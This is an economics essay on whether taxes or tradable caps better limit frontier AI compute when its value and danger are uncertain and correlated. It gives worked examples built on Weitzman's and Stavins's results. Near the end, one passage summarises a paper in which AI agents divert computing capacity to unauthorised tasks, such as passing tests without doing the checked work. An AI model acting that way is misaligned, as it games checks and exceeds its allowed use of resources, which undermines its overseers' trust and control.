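# Taxes or caps for frontier AI when costs and dangers are uncertain together

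## Why taxes and caps differ under uncertainty

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI systems and the work of training and running them. A government that wants less of this work than developers would choose has two standard economic tools. It can tax each unit, or it can cap the total and let developers trade permits. Economists have compared these tools since the 1970s, first for ordinary pollution and later for carbon dioxide. If the regulator knows everything, the choice between them makes almost no difference. It matters when the regulator must set the tax or cap before learning how valuable or harmful the activity is.

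### External harm and two ways to limit it

The case for either a tax or a cap rests on external harm, which is uncompensated harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists examples from AI, ranging from higher electricity bills near data centres to cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. A company deciding whether to train a larger model weighs the sales it expects against the price of the chips and power it must buy. If the model also makes it easier to attack a hospital's computers, most of that harm falls on other people, and the company leaves it out of the calculation. As a result, the company trains more than would be best for society as a whole.

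A tax is a charge per unit of activity. The regulator sets the charge in advance, and developers choose how much activity to undertake. Arthur Pigou laid the groundwork for such taxes in 1920, and in the pure form the charge equals the harm that one more unit does to others. A cap is a limit on total activity, also set in advance. The regulator divides the total into permits, which developers trade at a price set by the market. Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, traces tradable permits to the economist John Dales, who saw that trade would move them to the firms for which cutting back is most expensive.

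Both tools have reached AI policy. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of computing operations each company uses, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits.

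A tax or a cap must apply to something measurable, which we can call activity, or q. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the obvious candidate because cloud providers already meter and bill for computing. Regulators often count it too, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Christoph warns that compute is not the same as harm. The danger from each unit of compute can change even when the amount of compute stays the same.

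### Restraint costs what the forgone activity was worth

Marginal private benefit is the value to developers of one more unit of activity, minus the cost of producing it. Suppose it equals 100 − q, where q is the number of units. The first unit is then worth 99, the sixtieth 40 and the hundredth nothing, so unregulated developers stop at 100 units.

Writers on pollution call the cost of cutting back "abatement cost." An AI developer cuts back mostly by doing less, so its abatement cost is mostly what the missing training run would have earned beyond its expenses. Going from 100 units to 99 costs next to nothing, while going from 61 to 60 costs about 40, because that unit was worth about 40. Marginal abatement cost and marginal private benefit are therefore the same curve read from opposite ends. Karp and Traeger (2018) show this algebraically for carbon emissions in *Taxes Versus Quantities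 Reassessed*. Abatement is the gap between what a firm would have emitted and what it does emit, and its total cost is the profit lost across that gap, so the cost of the last unit abated equals the benefit of emitting it.

When pollution economists in the older literature write that abatement cost more than expected, the equivalent claim for AI is that frontier AI turned out to be more valuable than expected.

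### With full knowledge the two tools agree

Marginal damage is the expected harm to others from one more unit of activity. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm worth 40,000 counts as 40. Let marginal damage be 25 + 0.25q, where q is the number of units of activity, so each unit adds slightly more expected harm than the one before. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

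Activity is worth having as long as each additional unit benefits developers more than it harms everyone else. The benefit and harm of an additional unit are equal where 100 − q = 25 + 0.25q, which gives q = 60 and a value of 40 for both. A regulator can reach this point with either a tax or a cap. With a tax of 40, developers carry out every unit worth more than 40 to them and stop at 60. If the regulator instead caps activity at 60, developers bid for permits until the price reaches the value of the sixtieth unit, which is also 40. Either policy leaves society better off by 1,000 than no rule, because cutting activity from 100 units to 60 reduces developers' benefits by 800 and harm to others by 1,800.

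Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits the rigorous proof of the equivalence to a 1972 paper by Montgomery. The result also applies to AI, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows with a scenario in which countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. The paper classes this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Giving permits away instead of selling them can change who ends up with the money, but it doesn't change the amount of activity.

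### A surprise about value

A surprise is the part of a change that the regulator did not foresee when setting the rule. Only surprises make a tax and a cap lead to different results. If everyone can see that the curve will rise by 20 next year, the regulator can set next year's tax at 44 or next year's cap at 76, and the result is the same.

Let marginal private benefit be 100 + u − q, where u is +20 or −20 with equal odds. Developers learn u as they work, but the regulator sets the tax at 40 or the cap at 60 before knowing it.

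If each unit is worth 20 more than expected, the best amount of activity rises from 60 to 76. It rises by less than 20 because each additional unit does slightly more harm than the last. Under the tax, developers expand until a unit is worth only 40, which happens at 80, so they overshoot by 4. Under the cap, developers bid the permit price up to 60 but activity stays at 60, which is 16 too low. If each unit is instead worth 20 less than expected, the errors are the same size but in the opposite direction.

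| Surprise (u) | Best activity | Activity under the tax | Activity under the cap | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 76 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 160 |
| −20 | 44 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 160 |

The last two columns give the welfare loss, the value society loses because activity differs from what would have been best once the surprise is known. With good news, activity under the cap is 60 units, where one more unit is worth 60 to developers and costs others 40. That gap of 20 closes steadily over the next 16 units, forming a triangle on a graph, so the loss is half of 20 × 16, or 160. Under the tax, activity is 80 units, where the gap is 5 and closes over 4 units, so the loss is 10. The losses are the same size with bad news, so the expected losses are also 160 for the cap and 10 for the tax. Both rules are still better than having none, with the tax worth 1,000 on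 average and the cap 850.

Karp and Traeger describe the general pattern, in which activity responds too much to a surprise under a tax and not at all under a binding cap. Hsu gives an example from the financial crisis, which unexpectedly and sharply reduced the value of emitting carbon dioxide. American emissions fell by 6.6 per cent. In the permit scheme for power stations in nine north-eastern states, auction prices dropped by 30 per cent between June and September 2009. This gave polluters less reason to cut further just when cutting was cheap, whereas a tax would have kept the charge unchanged.

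### Weitzman's slope rule

How far each tool misses the best amount of activity depends on the slopes of two curves. The marginal damage curve has slope b, which is 0.25 in the model, and the marginal private benefit curve has slope f, which is 1. After a surprise of u, the best amount of activity moves by u/(b + f). Actual activity moves by u/f under the tax and stays fixed under the cap, so the tax misses by b/f times as much as the cap does. The loss grows with the square of the miss, so a slope ratio of one quarter makes the tax's loss one sixteenth of the cap's.

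The economist Martin Weitzman reached the general result in 1974. In the letters used above, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

σ²(f − b) / (2f²),

where σ² is the variance of u, the average of its square. Here that is 400 × 0.75 / 2 = 150, the difference between 160 and 10. The sign depends only on f − b. With surprises about the cost of restraint alone, a tax does better when the marginal damage curve is the flatter of the two, and a cap does better when it is the steeper. The size of the surprises decides how much is at stake, not which tool wins. (Readers of Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, should know that his commodity is clean air and not pollution. His "costs" are the costs of abatement and his "benefits" the damage avoided.)

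If the sixtieth unit of activity does nearly the same harm as the eightieth, a tax equal to that harm stays about right whatever developers discover, and they can be left to choose the amount. If harm climbs fast, the regulator has to fix the amount. Suppose marginal damage still equals 40 at 60 units but rises by 2 with each further unit. Good news then raises the best level of activity only to about 67, but the tax still sends it to 80. The expected losses become roughly 267 for the tax and 67 for the cap. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where planners would order that number rather than offer a price per flight and accept however many turned up.

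He also noticed that the tax's disadvantage can grow without limit under a wider range of conditions than its advantage can. The disadvantage does so as the damage curve becomes very steep, and also as the private benefit curve becomes very flat, because a small surprise then changes activity a lot. The advantage can do so only when both curves are nearly flat and the damage curve is the flatter of the two. A planner who hardly knows the slopes and mainly wants to avoid a very bad mistake therefore has some reason to lean towards the cap.

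### A surprise about damage alone

In Weitzman's result, uncertainty about danger does not affect the choice between a tax and a cap. Let marginal damage be 25 + v + 0.25q, with v at +20 or −20 and no surprise about value. If frontier AI proves more dangerous than expected (v = +20), the best level of activity falls to 44. Developers still stop at 60 under either a tax of 40 or a cap of 60, because the harm to others does not change what a unit is worth to them. The loss is 160 in both cases. Adar and Griffin (1976) showed the same result for air pollution in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*. Polluters respond to the price they pay and to their own costs, so a mistake about damage leads to the same amount of pollution under every instrument.

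The result still holds when both kinds of surprise occur, provided that they are independent. If separate coin tosses determine u and v, there are four equally likely outcomes. The average loss is 170 under the tax and 320 under the cap. Both figures have risen by 160, so the gap is still 150. After good news about value, the tax loses 250 if damage is high and 90 if it is low, while the cap loses nothing if damage is high and 640 if it is low. Bad news about value gives the same figures with high and low damage swapped. Because the tosses are independent, high and low damage are equally likely after either kind of news, so the shift towards the cap in one case cancels the shift towards the tax in the other.

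Weitzman thought it reasonable to treat uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about damage as independent, because abatement costs depended on technology and the damage from air pollution depended on things like the weather. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, showed that a correlation between the two can change whether a tax or a cap is better.

### What the model takes for granted

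This analysis assumes the curves are straight lines. Weitzman defended this as a good approximation near the expected optimum when surprises are small. A surprise of 20 on a curve that starts at 100 is perhaps small enough, but the approximation is harder to justify if the value of frontier AI could plausibly triple or collapse.

The formula for the cap's loss also holds only when the cap binds, which in this model requires u to stay above −40. If u fell to −50, developers would want only 50 units even without a rule, so permits would be worthless. The formula would then give a loss of 1,000, when the true figure is about 560.

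Each surprise shifts a whole curve up or down without changing its slope. Adar and Griffin found that when a surprise multiplies the cost curve instead, as better algorithms might do to the value of compute, the ranking of taxes and caps depends on the full distribution of the surprise as well as on the slopes. Weitzman found that uncertainty about the slope of the cost curve favours the cap.

The regulator cares about the average loss and has no aversion to the worst case beyond what marginal damage already includes. The regulator sets one number, a tax or a cap, before the surprise and keeps it for a while. Weitzman conceded that the comparison would lose its point if planners could revise their instruments continually and producers responded at once. How far AI is from that depends on how often a regulator can act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put frontier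 training runs in 2025 at one or two a year, by only a few companies, so even a rule revised yearly could govern a whole generation of models before the regulator corrected it.

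## How correlation changes the choice

Uncertainty about danger dropped out of the comparison only because the two coin tosses were independent. Suppose instead that the coins land the same way three times in four, so that when frontier AI is worth 20 more per unit than expected, its marginal damage is usually 20 higher too. The loss in each of the four outcomes is the same as before. When the coins agree, the loss is 250 under the tax and zero under the cap. When they disagree, it is 90 under the tax and 640 under the cap. With the new odds, the average loss is 210 under the tax and 160 under the cap.

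The tax now does worse than the cap by 50. By the slope rule it should still do better by 150, because the slopes of the curves and the size of the surprises haven't changed.

### A footnote and a sunny day

Weitzman allowed for this in a footnote to his remark that uncertainty about benefits does not appear in his formula. The footnote drops the assumption that costs and benefits are independent and corrects the formula. His producers are the firms that clean the air, and under a price they clean less when cleaning turns out to be expensive. If clean air also tends to be unusually valuable at those times, they cut back at the wrong time, and fixing the quantity "has better properties as a stabilizer". If cleaning tends to be expensive when clean air matters least, the cutback is well timed, and the price does better than the slopes alone suggest.

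Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, a chapter on the economist's career, writes that the profession largely forgot the footnote and remembered only that uncertainty about benefits does not matter. Stavins (1994) returned to the subject twenty years after Weitzman, in *Correlated Environmental Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, and his journal article followed in 1996.

One of his examples, which Karp and Traeger retell, concerns ozone near the ground, an ingredient of smog that irritates the lungs. A sunny day brings more ultraviolet radiation, which causes more ozone to form, so keeping it down to a given level costs more. The sun also draws people outdoors, where they breathe the ozone in, so each unit does more harm. The weather causes both the higher cost and the greater harm, and neither causes the other. Weitzman had connected the weather only with damage. Because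 sunshine also raises the cost of cleaning up, a tax would lead firms to clean up less just when the most people are outside.

### Deriving the formula

The shift ratio, k, measures how far marginal damage shifts on average for each unit shift in marginal private benefit. It equals the covariance of the two surprises, which is the average of u × v, divided by the variance of u. Equivalently, k is the correlation multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of damage surprises and divided by the spread of value surprises. The coins that agree three times in four have a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, so k is 0.5. When marginal private benefit is 20 higher than expected, marginal damage has a three-in-four chance of being 20 higher and a one-in-four chance of being 20 lower, so it is 10 higher on average.

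The tax and the cap differ only in the units that developers add under the tax after good news or drop after bad news. The advantage of the tax is therefore the value of those units to developers minus the harm they do to others.

If good news of 20 comes with a rise of 10 in marginal damage, developers under the tax expand from 60 units to 80. The value of a unit falls from 60 to 40 along the way, so the extra 20 units are worth 50 each on average, or 1,000 in total. The harm from a unit rises from 50 to 55, so the extra units do 1,050 of harm, a net loss to society of 50. Bad news leads to the same loss, because developers drop 20 units that were still worth 600 to them and would have done only 550 of harm.

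The general formula follows in the same way. After a surprise of u, activity under the tax changes by u/f. The expected price of 40 appears in both the value and the harm of these units, so it cancels. Two amounts are left:

- Measured from 40, the units are worth u/2 each on average, because the gain starts at u and has shrunk to nothing by the last unit.
- Measured from 40, they do harm of v + bu/(2f) each on average. The whole damage curve has shifted by v, and activity has also moved along it.

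Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by u/f gives the advantage of the tax after one particular pair of surprises:

u²/(2f) − bu²/(2f²) − uv/f.

The regulator cares about the average over all possible surprises. The average of u² is Var(u), the variance written as σ² in the slope rule, and the average of uv is the covariance, or k × Var(u). The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is therefore

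Var(u)/(2f²) × (f − b − 2fk).

When k is zero, this is Weitzman's slope rule again. Otherwise the tax wins only if

b/f < 1 − 2k.

Karp and Traeger derive the same condition for carbon dioxide by comparing triangles on a graph. In their setting, the correlation comes from lasting innovations.

The 2 in front of k doubles the weight of correlation. It is there because a surprise about damage applies in full to every extra unit the tax lets through, while a surprise about value applies in full only to the first unit and shrinks to nothing by the last, so it counts for half on average. As a result, the tax would lose to the cap once k passed one half, even if the damage curve were perfectly flat, which is the best case for a tax under the slope rule.

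Both surprises still average zero when they are correlated, so the regulator should still announce a tax of 40 or a cap of 60.

### Four shift ratios

The table shows the formula's results for good news of 20 (u = +20) at four values of k, assuming for now that marginal damage shifts by exactly k times as much as private benefit.

| Shift ratio (k) | Shift in marginal damage | Best activity | Activity under the tax | Activity under the cap | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap | Advantage of the tax |
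|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −10 | 84 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 360 | +350 |
| 0 | 0 | 76 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 160 | +150 |
| 0.5 | +10 | 68 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| 1.5 | +30 | 52 | 80 | 60 | 490 | 40 | −450 |

After bad news of 20, activity under the tax is 40 instead of 80, and the best levels are 36, 44, 52 and 68. The losses are the same, so the last column also gives the expected advantage.

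Developers do not respond to the harm to others, so activity is 80 under the tax and 60 under the cap in every row, and only the best level of activity changes. At k = −0.5, frontier AI turns out to be more valuable and safer than expected, so the best level rises substantially. The tax allows nearly all of that increase, and the cap allows none. At k = 0.5, the extra value comes with extra danger, so the best level rises by only 8 units, but the tax lets developers add 20.

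In the fourth row, each unit is worth 20 more to developers but does 30 more harm, so the best quantity falls from 60 units to 52. The best quantity falls like this whenever k is above 1. The tax lets developers go to 80, where the last unit is worth 40 to them and does 75 of harm to everyone else. The cap is also too loose, but only by 8 units. Karp and Traeger write that a positive shift ratio always lowers the loss under a cap. In this model that is true only up to k = 2, where the cap loses 160, the same as with no correlation. The cap is still better than the tax there, since the tax loses 810.

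In this model, correlation changes the value of the cap but not the value of the tax, when each is measured against having no rule. The tax is worth 1,000 on average in all four rows of the table, while the cap is worth 650, 850, 1,050 and 1,450 going down. Without a rule, developers would carry out 120 units after good news and 80 after bad. The tax removes 40 units in either case. Correlation makes those 40 units more harmful after one kind of news and less harmful after the other, which averages out. The cap removes 60 units after good news and only 20 after bad, so it cuts most when frontier AI is most valuable. This is a drawback if the activity is also safer then, and an advantage if it is more dangerous.

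Surprises about damage rarely follow surprises about value as exactly as the table assumes. With the coins that agree three times in four, k is 0.5, but damage sometimes moves the wrong way. The loss was 210 under the tax and 160 under the cap, compared with 90 and 40 in the third row. The part of the damage surprise unrelated to value adds 120 to both losses, so the tax's loss is still 50 larger. A regulator can therefore rank the two tools knowing only k, which is how far damage shifts on average when value shifts. The same k can come from a strong correlation or from a weak one combined with very uncertain damage.

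### The break-even point

The tax is exactly right at one shift ratio, and the cap is exactly right at another. After a surprise of u, the best level of activity moves by u(1 − k)/(b + f), which in this model is 0.8 × (1 − k) × u. Activity moves by u under the tax and does not move under the cap.

The cap is exactly right when k is 1. Good news then raises both curves by 20. They still cross at 60 units, where the value and the harm of the last unit are both 60 instead of 40. Developers want to expand, so they bid the permit price up to 60, but the extra harm cancels the extra value and no expansion is worthwhile.

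The tax is exactly right when k equals −b/f, which is −0.25 here. Good news of 20 then comes with a fall of 5 in the damage curve. Developers expand from 60 units to 80, which raises marginal damage by 5 along that curve. The two changes cancel, so marginal damage stays at 40, the same as the tax.

The two tools tie when the best level is midway between the levels they produce. After good news of 20, those levels are 60 and 80 units, so the tools tie when the best level is 70. This happens at k = 0.375, midway between −0.25 and 1, which for the two coins means agreeing 11 times in 16. Independent coins agree 8 times in 16, so three more agreements in every 16 cancel an advantage of 150.

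The break-even shift ratio, at which the tax and the cap do equally well, is (1 − b/f)/2. It rises to 0.5 when the damage curve is flat and falls to zero when the two curves are equally steep. With a flatter damage curve, what developers do under the tax is closer to the best response to a surprise about value alone, so it takes more correlation to favour the cap.

Karp and Traeger note that Weitzman's result and theirs are simple because both assume that surprises never change a curve's slope. A discovery might make harm rise faster with each further unit of activity while also making the activity more valuable. Shortle and Horan (2021), in *The Song Remains Not the Same*, argue that correlated surprises about the heights and slopes of the curves also matter, so k alone would not determine whether to choose a tax or a cap.

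### From tax to cap, and back

Correlation can overturn the slope rule in either direction. If events that raise both marginal private benefit and marginal damage above expectations are common enough, a cap can be better even though the damage curve is flatter than the benefit curve. A tax can be better despite a steeper damage curve if good news about value usually comes with good news about safety. Bennear presents both reversals as possible at reasonable levels of correlation.

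Stavins concluded that plausible parameter values would overturn the conventional choice of a tax and favour a cap, and that a change from cap to tax seemed less likely.

The formula suggests one reason. Where the slopes favour a tax, any shift ratio k above one half is enough to overturn it, however flat the damage curve is. Where they favour a cap, the ratio needed to overturn it falls without limit as the damage curve gets steeper. If the damage curve is twice as steep as the private benefit curve, a tax wins only when k is below −0.5, and if it is five times as steep, only when k is below −2. A ratio of −2 means that an unexpected rise of 20 in the value of a unit comes with an unexpected fall of 40 in the harm it does. A weak correlation can overturn either choice only when the two curves are almost equally steep.

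Correlation matters most where economists had been confident about the slopes. They generally agreed that the damage curve for carbon dioxide is nearly flat, because one year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, and many concluded that a tax must be better than a cap. Stavins (2020), in *Future of US Carbon-Pricing Policy*, says that more than twenty years passed before anyone applied his 1996 findings to climate policy. He argues that once correlation is included, the ranking depends on whether its effect is large enough to outweigh that of the slopes, which is an empirical question.

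### Costs and benefits in the older papers

Stavins and Weitzman both write in terms of abatement. Their terms correspond to those of the frontier AI model as follows:

| Frontier AI model | Papers on abatement |
|---|---|
| Activity that developers carry out | Activity that firms give up (abatement) |
| Marginal private benefit, steepness f | Marginal cost of abatement, slope C″ = f |
| Marginal damage, steepness b | Marginal benefit of abatement, slope B″ = −b |
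| Covariance of the two surprises, k × Var(u) | Covariance of marginal cost and marginal benefit, σ²<sub>bc</sub> |

B″ is negative because more abatement means less activity, and at lower levels of activity the next unit does less harm. In these symbols, the formula in Weitzman's footnote is

σ²B″/(2C″²) + (σ² − 2σ²<sub>bc</sub>)/(2C″),

where σ² is the variance of marginal cost. Replacing each symbol with its counterpart from the left-hand column gives the formula derived above.

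When Stavins writes that costs and benefits are positively correlated, he means that restraint tends to be expensive when it is most needed. For frontier AI, this happens when extra value and extra danger arrive together. The correlation is still positive if "benefits" is read as the value of AI and "costs" as its harm, because swapping two quantities does not change their correlation.

The size of the shift is easier to get wrong. The shift ratio divides by the spread of surprises about the cost of abatement, which for AI means surprises about its value to developers. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and damage surprises have twice the spread of value surprises. The shift ratio is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the cap is exactly right. Someone who swapped the two spreads would get 0.25, which is below the break-even point of 0.375, and would recommend the tax.

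### Foreseen changes do not count

The correlation in the formula is between shifts that the regulator does not expect when setting the tax or cap. Suppose everyone expects marginal private benefit to rise by 20 next year and marginal damage by 10. The regulator solves 120 − q = 35 + 0.25q and announces a tax of 52 or a cap of 68. Either one leads to the best level of activity, with no loss. In the third row of the earlier table, the same two shifts arrive after the regulator has fixed the tax at 40 or the cap at 60, and the loss is 90 under the tax and 40 under the cap.

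The value and danger of frontier AI could therefore rise together for ten years, with a correlation close to 1, and add nothing to the covariance term, because a regulator that foresaw both rises could write them into the rule in advance. Karp and Traeger make the same separation in their model of carbon dioxide, where they split abatement technology into a predictable trend and unexpected departures from it. The trend helps determine the best tax level, but it does not appear in their formula for ranking taxes and caps.

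Surprises in value and damage can be negatively correlated even while both series rise. For example, a regulator might expect value to rise by 20 each year and damage by 10. If value rises by 25 and damage by 8 in the first year, the surprises are +5 and −2. If value rises by 15 and damage by 12 in the second year, the surprises are −5 and +2. If that pattern is typical, k is −0.4 and the tax is the better tool.

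Estimating k from past data therefore requires a record of what people expected as well as what happened. In the ozone example, a regulator who knows that July is sunnier than January can set a separate July tax in advance, so k depends only on how ozone costs and exposure vary with the sunshine that the forecast missed.

How much of a change counts as a surprise also depends on how long the rule lasts. A regulator that resets the tax every January needs to forecast only one year ahead. If the tax lasts five years, the regulator must forecast all five at the start, and more of what happens is likely to be unexpected. A schedule of rising taxes or caps can still account for the changes the regulator foresees. But if the law allows only one tax or cap level for all five years, even a foreseen rise causes the same kind of error as a surprise, because the level cannot adjust to it.

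## Which way the correlation runs for AI

The correlation between cost and danger is positive for frontier AI. The cost in Stavins's result is the cost of restraint, which rises along with the danger as AI gets cheaper. Using the cost of AI itself would make the correlation look negative and suggest that frontier AI calls for a tax.

Suppose the sixtieth unit of activity brings a developer 100 in sales and costs 60 to produce, so leaving it out costs the developer 40. If the production cost unexpectedly falls to 40, leaving it out costs 60. The fall of 20 in the cost of AI therefore raises the cost of restraint by 20, so u = +20. If the same event makes each unit do 10 more harm, v = +10 and the shift ratio k is 0.5. This is above the break-even value of 0.375, so the cap does better.

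### A shift in the curve or a movement along it

Cheaper AI can also increase total harm without adding to the correlation. Suppose u is +20 but each unit does as much harm as the regulator expected. Under the tax of 40, developers expand from 60 units to 80, and total harm rises from 1,950 to 2,800. If u is −20 instead, they cut back to 40 units, and total harm falls to 1,200. Over many such surprises, value and total harm would rise and fall together. But the damage curve doesn't move, so k is zero and the tax is still better by 150.

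The slope b in the formula already accounts for the extra harm. As activity goes from 60 units to 80, marginal damage rises along the curve from 40 to 45. Someone who mistook that 5 for a shift in the curve would set k at 5/20, or 0.25, and estimate the tax's advantage at 50 instead of 150. If the damage curve were twice as steep, the tax would be better by 100, but the same double counting would make the cap look better by 100.

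We can avoid this by holding activity at 60 units and asking whether the sixtieth unit does more harm than expected. The answer depends on what the rule measures. A better algorithm can make a given amount of compute more dangerous, while a cheaper chip mostly lets developers buy more compute.

### Surprises that raise value and danger together

Karp and Traeger describe the correlations in Stavins's work as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the pollution problem, as sunshine does in the ozone example. With AI, the ability that customers pay for is often also the ability that causes harm. A model that writes better software, for example, can also write better malware. If a model turns out more able than anyone expected, customers will pay more for it, and people who want to misuse it can do more with it. Unless safeguards improve at the same time, u and v both rise and k is positive.

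Capability can also reach more people, including less careful ones. The blogger felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that hardware and algorithms keep improving while a limit on capability is in force, so more actors can afford to reach the limit. If the newcomers are paying customers, each unit of training earns developers more and also does more harm, which again makes k positive. The sign can change if people get the capability from a free copy, because developers may then lose sales while careless use still grows.

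### Surprises that move them in opposite directions

Cheaper safeguards work the other way. Suppose a developer spends 30 per unit of activity on safeguards because its customers or the law demand them. A new method then halves the price of protection. The developer buys a third more protection for 20 and keeps the remaining 10. Each unit is worth 10 more to the developer and does, say, 8 less harm, so k is −0.8. The best level of activity rises from 60 units to about 74. A tax on activity allows 70, and a cap holds activity at 60. (If the developer was spending nothing on safeguards and still sees no reason to buy any, the new method changes neither curve.)

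A regulator could instead tax estimated risk, charging for each unit of compute according to the harm that assessors expect from it. Christoph similarly proposes weighting permits by risk to reward safety work. If the developer buys the same extra protection under a risk tax, it saves 10 on safeguards and 8 on the charge. Each unit of compute is then worth 18 more to the developer after tax and does 8 less harm, so the correlation is still negative. Cheaper safeguards never make a unit worth less to the developer under either tax, because it can always keep its old level of protection and pay less for it.

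Cheaper safeguards add nothing to the covariance between cost and danger when both are measured per unit of risk. They make each unit of risk cheaper to remove, but a correctly estimated unit does the same expected harm as before. The argument that safeguards make the correlation positive, because they reduce both cost and danger, mixes units by measuring cost per unit of risk removed and danger per unit of compute.

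Gan (2026) describes the bad-news version of this surprise in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where a regulator must set the rules before learning how productive safety research will be. Without protection, the final model in Gan's scenario is about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If research proves weak, meeting the same ceiling can require years of delay. Each unit of compute is then more dangerous than the regulator hoped and worth less to developers, who must spend more to make it acceptable.

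Safety research can also make models more capable, which weakens the negative link. A second model, in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes this possibility. For the technologies tested, committing to a constant rule before knowing how well safety research works loses little unless the research also advances capability. The result comes from a scenario built on risk judgments, so it is only weak evidence about actual policy.

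AI may also help defenders more than attackers. If an unexpectedly able model finds software flaws and the software's owners repair them before anyone exploits them, the owners will pay for the model and each unit does less harm, so k is negative. If attackers exploit the flaws before they are repaired, the same improvement in the model makes k positive.

An accident can raise estimated danger and reduce demand at the same time. Customers cancel orders and insurers raise their prices, while assessors conclude that each unit is more harmful than they thought. With u at −20 and v at +20, the best level of activity falls to 28 units. Developers cut back to 40 under the tax because customers have left, but stay at 60 under the cap. The loss is 90 under the tax and 640 under the cap, the same as when the two coins landed on different sides. But an accident that also demonstrates a model's abilities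 might attract customers, and then k would be positive.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes another way for value to fall as danger rises. AI agents working for firms divert some computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to check. More diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. With the same installed capacity, the economy can settle into a state with little diversion and high profits or one with a lot of diversion and low profits. An unexpected shift to the high-diversion state would probably lower u and raise v. Pinter does not analyse such a shift, and the paper's central parameter values, which language models supplied, allow only a state with fairly little diversion.

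### Adding up the causes

The table gives the signs for each cause.

| Cause of surprise | Value of a unit (u) | Marginal damage (v) | Shift ratio (k) | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is more able than expected | up | up | positive | cap |
| Capability reaches more paying users, some less careful | up | up | positive | cap |
| Safeguards become cheaper | up | down | negative | tax |
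| AI helps defenders more than attackers | up | down | negative | tax |
| An accident raises estimated danger and lowers demand | down | up | negative | tax |
| Production becomes cheaper, with no change in harm per unit | up | unchanged | zero | neither |

These signs come from reasoning about how each cause works, not from measurements. The opposite surprise reverses the signs of both u and v, so k keeps its sign. For example, a disappointing model is worth less and is also less dangerous.

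Three of the six rows are negative and two are positive, but these counts do not determine the sign of the overall correlation. The regulator needs the total covariance, which is the sum of the contributions from each cause. When the causes are independent, each contributes the average of the product of its own u and v. Dividing the total by the variance of u from all causes gives k.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether models are more or less capable than expected, moving value by 20 and damage by 15 in the same direction. This adds 20 × 15 = 300 to the covariance and 400 to the variance of u. A second toss makes safeguards cheaper or more expensive, moving value by 10 and damage by 8 in opposite directions. This adds −80 to the covariance and 100 to the variance. The totals are 220 and 500, so k is 0.44 and the cap is better by about 33. A third toss, for accidents, moves value and damage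 by 10 each in opposite directions. The totals become 120 and 600, k falls to 0.2, and the tax is better by 105.

Surprises about production cost alone also matter. If the third toss moves only production cost, by 10 either way, the covariance stays at 220 but the variance of u rises to 600. That lowers k from 0.44 to 0.37, just below the break-even value, and the tax is better by 5.

In practice the causes are unlikely to be independent. felipecalerof suggests that AI will be most useful for alignment and control work when it is close to having dangerous capabilities. An unexpectedly capable model might then make safeguards cheaper, so the extra value from one cause would tend to coincide with the reduction in harm from another. The total covariance also includes these cross-effects, and this one is negative.

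### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build a link between value and danger into a formal model of the economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

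After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of δ × Q, where Q is the technology's quality and δ measures how harmful it is in that sector. The sector's output also grows in proportion to Q, so a better technology raises output and damage by the same percentage. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that misuse does more harm when the technology is more capable. For example, AI that writes better produces more effective disinformation.

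Even if damages grow in proportion to quality, k need not equal 1. For the unit that sells for 100, costs 60 to produce and does 40 of harm, a surprise improvement of 10 per cent raises sales by 10 and harm by 4, so k is 0.4, just enough to favour the cap. If the unit instead sells for 140 and costs 100 to produce, sales rise by 14 and harm still rises by 4, so k is only about 0.29 and the tax is better. This arithmetic works only for small surprises, because proportional changes also alter the slopes of both curves.

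The paper's main result is that faster growth in the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption if damage after a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that potential damage grows faster too. Another is that more of the technology's value lies in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. In the paper's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. If damage would be smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

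Everyone in Acemoglu and Lensman's model knows the growth rate from the start, so the faster growth is a foreseen trend and adds nothing to the covariance. If it came as a surprise, the case for slower adoption would correspond to a k above 1 in the linear model, which strongly favours a cap. The case for faster adoption would correspond to a k below 1, where either tool could be better.

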